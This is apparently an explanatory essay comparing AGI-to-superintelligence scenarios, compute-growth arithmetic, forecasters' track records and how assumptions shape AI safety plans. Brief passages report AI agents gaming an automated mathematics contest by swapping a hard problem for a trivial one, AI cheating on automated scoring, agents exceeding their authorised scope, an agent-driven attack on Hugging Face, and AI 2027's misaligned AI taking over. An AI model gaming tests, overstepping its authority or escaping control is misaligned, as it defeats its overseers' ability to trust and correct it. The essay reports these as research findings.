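The two camps agree on several policies despite the differences in the table. Neither thinks developers can reliably prevent misalignment yet, so both want to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current AI from controlling critical systems. Both support independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI inside a company would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it unlikely.

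Some of their shared forecasts already look too cautious. They thought AI might master most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra has already come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If OpenAI's mathematical results hold up, and mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed within a year of being made.

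Both camps also expected that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects, and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

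Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect a shortage of real-world data and other external obstacles to keep such improvement from producing superintelligence. A direct test would be possible once AI does nearly all of a company's research. If the company's agents still took years to become reliable enough for ordinary offices and hospitals, that would favor Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation.

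## From AGI to systems that outperform large organisations

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) considers many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to hold AI back, and concludes that AI might still get past them and reach superintelligence within a decade or two.

AGI here means a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, the level Morris and colleagues call "Competent". An artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in nearly every field that matters to people. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, an ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. At that speed, an ASI compared with 20,000 experts would do more than 200,000 years of expert work in one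 year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and give it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances, so Amodei's whole country of geniuses might meet this standard, although no single genius in it would.

### A score for intelligence in general

The formal idea behind this definition comes from two of the report's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a universal measure of intelligence in 2007:

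Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world and a rule for giving rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and Scientist AI would apply the same rule to its theories.

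An agent can't make up for mediocre results in simple environments by excelling in a few complex ones. Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.119, while an agent that earns 0.6 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores 0.106.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, so no one can use the measure to determine how close GPT-6 Astra is to superintelligence. The measure is useful for showing that the scale continues far beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues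 acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in ours.

### Six advantages of digital minds

An AI is a program, which gives it advantages that no amount of training could give a person. Genewein and colleagues list six:

- Input and output speed: current models can take in several books within seconds. An AI lawyer could read every document in a large case before its first meeting with the client.
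- Thinking speed: more computing power lets an AI reason faster or follow many lines of thought at once. An AI engineer could work through 1,000 bridge designs while a person considered one.
- Memory: an AI can memorise more and keep more in mind at once. It could check a tax return against a country's entire tax code without looking anything up.
- Independence from hardware: a program can move to a newer computer, or to another city if its data centre floods.
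- Exact copying: a copy includes everything the original has learned. A hospital that had spent a year training an AI to read X-rays could run 500 of them the next morning and pause them once the queue had cleared.
- Sharing experience: if one copy learns to recognise a new type of bank fraud, it can pass on the full record. Identical copies can even combine the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, whereas people have to put what they know into words.

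These advantages grow as computers improve, but they also have drawbacks. If the original X-ray reader overlooks a rare tumour, so will all 500 copies, while 500 doctors would probably not all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues add that brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, and that a recording of somebody else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to make them.

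### Copied human brains

The economist Robin Hanson built a detailed scenario around copying digital minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls these minds "ems", short for brain emulations. To make an em, engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of it on a computer. They need to know how each type of cell responds to its inputs, but they don't need to understand intelligence.

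In Hanson's story, employers mostly copy the few hundred most productive people. Competition among the copies pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running one. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times faster than a person, so it experiences a year in under nine hours. Some copies exist only for a task lasting a few hours. The economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary people live off their investments.

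Hanson expected emulation to arrive before other forms of human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. His economics would still apply to other digital minds. If a firm can run another competent AI accountant for $2 an hour, a human accountant can't charge much more for the same work. The main difference is that an emulation would start with the motives of a known person, while a trained AI's motives may be uncertain.

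### Ten times more effective compute each year

The number of digital minds a company can run depends on its effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment, and 3 for more efficient algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10.

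一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, explains the report's main thought experiment. Suppose models stop improving at human level, and the world can run only 1,000 AGIs at first. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it can run 100 million after five years. The result changes greatly if one of the factors stops growing:

| What keeps improving | Yearly growth | AGIs after five years |
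|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 10 (rounded) | 100 million |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 1.8 million |
| Hardware and investment | 3.75 | 740,000 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 | 7,600 |

Continued growth in investment is the weakest assumption over a decade. If spending grew 2.5-fold each year, $1 billion a year would become about $9.5 trillion after ten years, nearly a third of the current American economy, and the AI industry already spends far more than $1 billion. Revenue from AI could pay for several more years of growth, but could not sustain this rate indefinitely. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) allows for physical and economic limits and gives a more cautious estimate of over a billion times more agents within a decade. Even that would require the number of agents to grow nearly eightfold every year.

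Buying more chips doesn't make each calculation cheaper, so investment doesn't change the cost of a given piece of work. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut that cost by a factor of 4.5 a year, and the report's example uses a factor of 4. Suppose a review of every medical record in a country would need $1 billion of computing today, which only a government could afford. It would cost about $244,000 after six years (1 billion ÷ 4^6), which would fit a hospital's budget, and $954 after ten, which a single doctor could afford.

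This example relies heavily on algorithms improving. If they stopped improving after three years and only hardware kept improving, the review would still cost about $914,000 in year ten, nearly 1,000 times as much as in the report's example. Past improvements don't guarantee another decade of them. The thought experiment also supposes that models stop getting smarter while algorithms still become three times more efficient each year. That is possible, because researchers can make an existing ability cheaper without adding a new one, but whatever stopped models from getting smarter might well slow the efficiency gains too.

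Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență* rightly stresses that these figures extrapolate past trends and aren't firm predictions. Falling costs could matter a great deal even if AI never reached superintelligence. In the November follow-up essay *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) calls this prospect "cognitive industrialization", in which intellectual work becomes cheap and automated on a huge scale.

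### Larger models and new kinds of algorithm

The report describes four routes from AGI to ASI: larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, collectives of agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. All four can proceed at once, and progress on one can speed up another.

Larger scale means bigger models, more training data and more computing power, including more time to reason about each question. Scaling is the only route with enough history for a statistical forecast. Performance has often followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing brings a similar proportional improvement. If each tenfold increase cut a model's errors by a fifth, for example, 100,000 times as much computing would cut them by about two thirds (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The improvement would be predictable but increasingly expensive. A larger model also needs more data. Without it, a smaller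 model with better training can outperform it.

Steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden leap on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 61%. Anyone who tested only the whole task might think the system had gained a new ability.

More computing power helps much less when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra item doubles the work of solving a scheduling problem exactly, 1,000 times more computing allows only about ten more items. The best chess programs have learned which moves are worth examining, so they don't examine every possible game. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect further progress to need better methods as well as more computing.

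They distinguish two degrees of change in algorithms. The milder kind extends today's approach, which trains a large neural network on human data, refines it and then mostly leaves its settings fixed. Researchers are trying to add:

- continual learning, which GPT-6 Astra lacks
- much longer working memory (in a standard model, a text ten times as long takes 100 times as much work to relate every word to every other, while newer designs aim to make it ten times)
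- internal models of the world, in which a system can try out a plan before acting

Genewein and colleagues think some of these are necessary even for AGI. In *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, fasterplease quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as saying that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" of this sort.

The more radical kind of change would replace the current approach, perhaps with chips that work more like brain cells or with systems that learn by trial and error from the start. Nobody can forecast such a change from past data. A promising idea might also look unimpressive until somebody tested it at full scale, and that test would run on equipment designed for the old approach. Companies are likely to risk such a test only when the old approach stops producing gains, so an apparent plateau might increase the chance of a breakthrough.

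### What could slow the transition

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions and something that might offset each. The table's last column is partly an inference from how the routes work.

| Friction | What could go wrong | What might offset it | Routes it would slow most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of new, high-quality data | Simulations and data that AI generates | Larger scale |
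| Resource demand | Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency | Larger scale, collectives |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's kind of model can't reach AGI | New kinds of algorithm | All except new algorithms |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | AI researchers | New algorithms, recursive improvement |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Direct interaction with the world, large groups of AIs | Larger scale, recursive improvement |
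| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman ability quickly and reliably | AI that helps to write and mark tests | Recursive improvement, collectives |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition | All four |

Developers have several ways to work around a shortage of training data. One is to train models on the better answers they find when given extra computing power, as happens with Agent-3 in the AI 2027 scenario. This requires a reliable way to tell which answers are better, because training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can make them worse.

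The report takes a fairly optimistic view of whether AI could sustain progress as research gets harder. Chip progress needed an 18-fold increase in researchers over four decades. If the number of AI researchers a company could run grew tenfold a year, it would increase 18-fold in about 15 months. That growth rate assumes rising investment, but even with constant spending, the increase would take only about two years if the cost of running each AI researcher fell to a quarter each year. That is still far quicker than training people. However, extra researchers wouldn't shorten experiments, and nobody knows how many researchers the next advance will require.

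The evaluation problem seems more serious because it gets worse as systems improve. Once AI surpasses every expert, people can no longer judge an answer by comparing it with their own. Chess programs can be compared by playing one another, but there is no equivalent contest for general intelligence. AI systems may also cheat when scoring is automated. Genewein and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident and a case study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Several other agents tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. These agents could not punish the cheats, but their reaction suggests that AI could help to police such systems if people gave it a reliable way to report problems.

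Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that the frictions all stem from a shortage of reliable feedback from the real world, which more computing can't fix. They imagine an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding a supplier to checking the delivery. If websites give correct, up-to-date information 90% of the time at each step, the purchase succeeds 53% of the time (0.9^6). At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. They recommend redesigning online services so that agents can verify each result.

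The calculation assumes that the agent never retries. If it noticed every failure and could retry the step once, with the same chance of success, the 53% would rise to 94%. But a second attempt doesn't help if the agent has already paid a fraudulent supplier, so the argument is strongest for irreversible steps. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, and they present commercial supply networks as a promising source of the feedback AI needs. They do propose experiments that could prove them wrong.

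### Many fast minds or one new idea

The thought experiment with 100 million AGIs depends on whether many ordinary minds can substitute for an exceptional idea. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast AGIs would amount to superintelligence. Large human organisations already achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. 一色 notes that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in four and a half days of the attack on its systems, roughly one every 22 seconds, and concluded that the methods were ordinary and only the scale was new. But more attempts help with breaking into a computer system because it mostly requires finding a weakness among many possible ones.

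The main reason for doubt is the abstraction barrier, an idea of co-author Alexander Lerchner. A modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, would have no calculus, no theory of gravity and no concept of electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. Hassabis has proposed a similar test for superintelligence, asking whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He says today's systems could not.

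If each of a million AGIs had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a new idea within a year, the chance that at least one of them would find it is 63%. With 100 million AGIs, success would be almost certain. But if the idea required a concept that none of them could form, their chance would be zero however many there were. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a gap.

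Recombining existing ideas is hard to distinguish from creating a new concept. Einstein built general relativity on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. A large group of AIs might likewise find what a new theory needs in a neglected area of mathematics. However, Genewein and colleagues think AI's achievements so far, including proofs of new theorems, fall mostly within frameworks that people had already created.

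Ideas about the physical world also need testing, so Amodei's point about slow experiments applies. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers didn't confirm his prediction of how gravity bends light until the solar eclipse of 1919, which faster thinking wouldn't have brought forward.

Large numbers of AGIs therefore seem most likely to match big organisations in work that can be split into parts and easily checked, such as writing software. Such work makes up much of the economy, which could change profoundly as a result. Matching organisations only in this work would still fall short of the report's definition, because some of the ten-year problems in an entire research field require a new concept.

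### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some of its limits are the same as those Amodei gives for his geniuses, such as slow experiments, incomplete data and the speed of light. Even at that speed, a message to the opposite side of the Earth takes 0.067 seconds, which would feel like more than a minute to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person. The report adds other limits from physics, mathematics and logic:

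- Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so computing can't become free.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- Some problems need more computing than any machine could provide, and no program can answer certain questions at all, such as whether every possible program will eventually stop.

We can infer little from these limits about whether an ASI could achieve a particular feat. No computer could examine every possible game of chess, but programs beat the world champion without doing so. Similarly, even if nobody could predict a cell's behaviour perfectly, an ASI might still be able to cure cancer. The report leaves open whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. fasterplease suspects, from the mere mention of such feats, that the researchers think an ASI might manage them.

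Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or progress fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They can't rule out a much faster transition through recursive improvement. Progress would stop exactly at human level only if several of the frictions could not be overcome. Smooth progress would bring a series of large changes to society rather than a single change when AGI arrived.

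The whole analysis assumes that researchers will make these systems safe enough to use, which the report calls "by no means a given". If they fail, companies may be unable to trust powerful AI with research at all, and misalignment would become another friction on the way to ASI.

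## Where the scenarios agree, where they differ and how earlier ones fared

The table compares the seven cases, which apply the idea of AGI to very different things, from a product already on sale to a network that nobody owns. The danger listed for GPT-6 Astra is the one that led OpenAI to shelve the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Case | One system or many? | Acts on its own? | Highest ability | Speed and number | Main limits | Who controls it | Main danger |
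|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra as AGI | One model | Yes, on tasks people set | Research mathematics, unfamiliar games | Many instances at once | Lasting learning, judgement | OpenAI and its customers | Agents exceeding their authorised scope |
| AI 2027 | Copies of one company's models | Yes, eventually against its developer | Above all humans in every field | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed (Agent-4) | Computing power for experiments | A company and a few officials, or the AI itself | Misaligned AI takes over |
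| Amodei's geniuses | Copies of one model | Yes, for weeks | Above Nobel winners in most fields | Millions, at 10–100 times human speed | Slow experiments, missing data, institutions | AI companies, under laws he wants | Misaligned AI, misuse, seizure of power |
| Patchwork AGI | Many specialists | Yes, by trading services | General ability that no member has | Grows as agents connect | Cost of coordination | Nobody, unless agent markets have rules | General ability that nobody has tested |
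| Scientist AI | One predictor | No | At least matches the agents it checks | Not specified | People must act on its answers | Whoever asks the questions | Agents with goals of their own |
| Normal technology | Many products | Only under supervision | Superhuman at some tasks | Spreads over decades | Habits, organisations, safety, law | Users, firms and regulators | Accidents and misuse after release |
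| From AGI to ASI | One system or millions of instances | Yes | Above tens of thousands of coordinated experts | 1,000 AGIs become 100 million in five years (thought experiment) | Data, energy, new concepts and four other frictions | Left open | Failure to make such systems safe |

The accounts differ on how fast AI will advance, but they agree on several other points. Bengio, Amodei, Genewein and AI 2027 all say developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system will pursue the aims they intended. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, though they are much calmer about the consequences. None of the seven cases treats human ability as a ceiling for every task or assumes that intelligence alone removes every obstacle.

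### The assumptions behind the differences

The scenarios' dates depend most on whether AI speeds up its own development. If AI doubled the pace of research and kept it there, ten years' worth of progress would take five years. If the multiplier started at 2 and doubled every three months, the same progress would take just under one year. AI 2027 depends on a multiplier that keeps rising like this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this feedback loop would get very far, while Genewein and colleagues count it as one of four routes to superintelligence. Amodei takes it more seriously than he did in 2024.

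Whether real-world bottlenecks slow AI's effects is partly separate from how fast AI improves itself, because an AI company can do much of its research on its own computers, but a hospital cannot treat patients that way. AI could therefore improve itself quickly inside companies while its effects outside them are slow. For example, a company might have a superintelligence in 2028 that designs excellent drugs, none of which reaches patients before the 2030s. The seven cases give this combination little attention, and in AI 2027 it lasts only months. Change could also be fast without much self-improvement. In Amodei's 2024 essay, most of the effect comes from running many copies of a very capable system, whether or not it improves itself.

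General ability might be concentrated in one system or spread across many. Astra's breadth is evidence for a single system, as are the experiments in which teams of agents did no better on average than single agents. Cost, however, favours many systems. A mixture seems likely, with a few general models directing many cheap ones.

Scientist AI depends on the assumption that AI can be very useful without being an agent. The demand for agents is evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't show what would be safest.

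### Cases that can be true together

Several of the scenarios could be true at once because they concern different questions. If Brockman is right that AGI is here, its arrival changed little overnight, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by writing that AGI is not a milestone. A Scientist AI guardrail could check the actions of the AI geniuses Amodei describes, or of agents trading in a market. A patchwork is also a type of collective, which Genewein and colleagues list as one route to superintelligence.

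Other scenarios could happen in sequence. AI might spread as a normal technology for some years while companies automated their research, then produce something like the country of geniuses, and later a superintelligence. Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team have jointly accepted the first part of this sequence, though they disagree by decades about how long it will last.

### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

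Kokotajlo had used the method of AI 2027 in an earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Each year in the story is a plausible continuation of the last. AI 2027 credits it with predicting several developments, including training runs costing $100 million and "chain of thought", in which a model reasons by writing out intermediate steps.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, grades 35 of that scenario's predictions. The yearly figures add up to 19 fully correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Some decline is natural because the scenario builds each year on guesses about the year before.

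Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had correctly expected AI assistants to become important by 2026, along with groups of agents that call on and review one another. Chip factories took longer to build than he expected. He predicted that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and now puts the number in the billions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that American limits on chip exports and a strong AI player of the board game Diplomacy arrived in late 2022, when he had predicted them for 2024 and 2025 respectively.

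His clearest miss was his prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would help split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He now thinks he was probably wrong, although he isn't sure how much hidden influence AI has.

He was also right about agents partly for the wrong reason. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A correct prediction therefore does not show that its author understood the cause. This matters for AI 2027 because its later events depend on one particular mechanism.

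Kokotajlo also says that AI 2027 has more chances to go wrong than the 2021 essay did, which limits how far the essay's record carries over. The essay covered the steps from systems that predict text to agents. AI 2027 adds very large teams of agents, continual learning, new model designs and an explosion in research speed.

In "What will GPT-2030 look like?" (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to be superhuman at particular tasks, including programming, hacking and mathematics, and to run as many copies that pool what they learn. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that part of this may come early, but copies do not yet pool what they learn.

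### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it divided the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. Progress in 2025 was at about 65%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, such as coding agents catching on while general-purpose assistants struggled to find users. The last two rows of the table below come from a second round of grading in August 2026.

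| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
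| China begins to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

In that second round, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The two rounds aren't directly comparable because the second left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. The result for 2025 alone also ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on the averaging method.

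The graders considered public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. The speedup of AI research also scored very low, at 17%. One author explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Nobody measures this well. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, programmers took longer when they could use AI, while Anthropic staff later reported that AI doubled their coding speed.

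The choice of measure can matter even more than the averaging. In 2025, the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time on METR's benchmark grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, looks instead at real work inside AI companies in 2026, where AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Naam calculates that AI 2027 overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete more than a hundredfold, though he acknowledges that AI 2027 expected a significant gap between benchmarks and real work.

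### A faster pace inside Anthropic

In November 2026, a new estimate put reality ahead of the scenario by the scenario's most important measure. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling.

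Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

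The group had already pushed its dates later during 2025 and brought them forward in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise forecasts when the evidence changes, but it would be unwise to build a plan around any one forecast when they move this far within a year.

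METR's estimate has weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmark data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reasonably argues that publishing the evidence could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

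The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both can be true, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

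Naam's short tasks are also consistent with METR's faster pace, because most of the acceleration comes from people using AI as a research assistant. A researcher who hands over dozens of ten-minute tasks a day can get much more done, even if the AI cannot run a week-long project alone.

### How much a good record proves

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that the scenario's detail made it less likely to come true, but values the detail for giving people specific hypotheses to examine. A detailed story also contains fewer independent predictions than it seems to. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions graded for 2025 concerned computing power, so one good guess about investment could make several of them accurate.

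Readers also hear more about the forecasters who did well. If 100 people each published a scenario with a 5% chance of matching events closely, about five would look impressive by luck alone. *2025 in AI predictions* helps correct for this because it includes failed predictions too. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the collection rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, which it rates as false.

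"Situational Awareness" (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong.

More cautious forecasters have also made large errors. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and people with strong forecasting records. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup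 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The errors go in both directions. In a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting on benchmarks gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. It also points out that someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little about how close AGI is can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect AGI late. Narayanan and Kapoor hold roughly this view, so high scores alone would not refute them.

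### Observations that would tell the cases apart

A sustained doubling of research pace would count against the view that AI cannot speed up its own development much. It would still fall short of the scenario in AI 2027, where the speedup keeps rising steeply through 2027. If outside investigators returned to Anthropic in late 2027 and still found a twofold speedup, AI would appear to be accelerating its own development, but only weakly. To establish what caused the speedup, they would have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra spending and publish more of the evidence.

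Sceptics have also made predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving and nothing particularly scary will have happened. METR's estimate and the Hugging Face attack already make both predictions look doubtful, but "meaningfully" and "scary" are vague enough that people could dispute this, so a numerical prediction would be a better test.

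Reliable learning on the job would remove the main objection to calling a system like Astra AGI. An AI accountant would show this kind of learning if it made 20 mistakes in its first week at a firm and one a week by its third month, without anybody rewriting its instructions. If such systems became common, much of the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down would no longer be an obstacle. Their case would be stronger if benchmark scores kept rising through 2027 while the length of real tasks at OpenAI and Google stayed near 15 minutes.

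The best evidence for the patchwork hypothesis would be teams of cheap specialists that beat the best single model on the same budget in most fields, not only in finance. Teams made up of copies of one model would be weak evidence.

Scientist AI needs a working example, such as a predictor without goals that matches the best agents at explaining new scientific results, or a guardrail built on such a predictor that catches dangerous plans that guardrails built on ordinary language models miss. The best support for Amodei's account would be new kinds of treatment reaching patients after much shorter trials, since that would show AI overcoming a limit outside the computer. For the step from AGI to superintelligence, the strongest evidence would be a successful scientific theory built on a concept that experts could not trace to earlier human work.

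## How assumptions about AGI shape technical safety plans

AI companies have to choose safety measures before anyone knows which of the seven cases is closest to the truth, so their choices depend on what they expect AGI to be. A company that expects a single powerful model will test and guard that model. Those measures would offer little protection if AGI instead formed from thousands of ordinary agents trading services.

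In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for an AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is the "Exceptional" level on Morris and colleagues' scale. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later.

These plans aim to prevent harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because developers can't safely wait for such harm to happen and learn from it. They focus on harm from people who misuse AI and from misaligned AI. To address misalignment, developers would first try to train a model that pursues the aims they intended. In case that fails, they would also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be disloyal.

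### Five assumptions at Google DeepMind

| Assumption | Measures it supports | What would fail if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Today's kind of AI continues | Training methods and monitors designed for current models | If a new kind of AI took over, many of the measures would not fit it |
| Human level is no ceiling | AI that helps people check AI | Little, because experts could still judge the work themselves |
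| Timing is uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Measures that developers can add to existing models at short notice | If AGI were decades away, slower research with stronger guarantees would have been a better investment |
| Progress may accelerate | AI that does safety research | Little, because people would have time to do more of the research |
| Ability grows roughly in step with computing power, data and research effort | Testing each model and preparing for the next | A model could gain dangerous abilities before anybody was ready |

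Shah and colleagues mainly discuss the consequences of being wrong about the kind of AI and about continuity, and the other entries in the last column follow from their reasoning. Being wrong about human level, timing or acceleration would do little harm, because they treat superhuman AI, AGI by 2030 and runaway progress as possibilities to prepare for. If none of them happens, the preparation will mostly have wasted money.

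The evidence for acceleration is inconclusive. Progress speeds up if r, the exponent in the software feedback loop, is above 1. In computer chess, which has the best data, r is estimated at 0.83, just below that level. The median estimate is above 1 in four other fields, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure that r is.

Being wrong about continuity would be much worse. Shah and colleagues assume that a modest increase in computing power and research won't produce an enormous increase in general ability. They don't assume that AI will improve steadily from month to month. Suppose a company runs its safety tests each time effective compute has grown fourfold. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would test about every seven months. If the same growth took a tenth of the time, it would test about every three weeks. Effective compute would still grow fourfold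 between tests, but staff would have only three weeks to fix whatever they found.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it studied smaller runs. This decision relies on continuity, because it makes sense only if the small runs reveal the problems that the large one would have.

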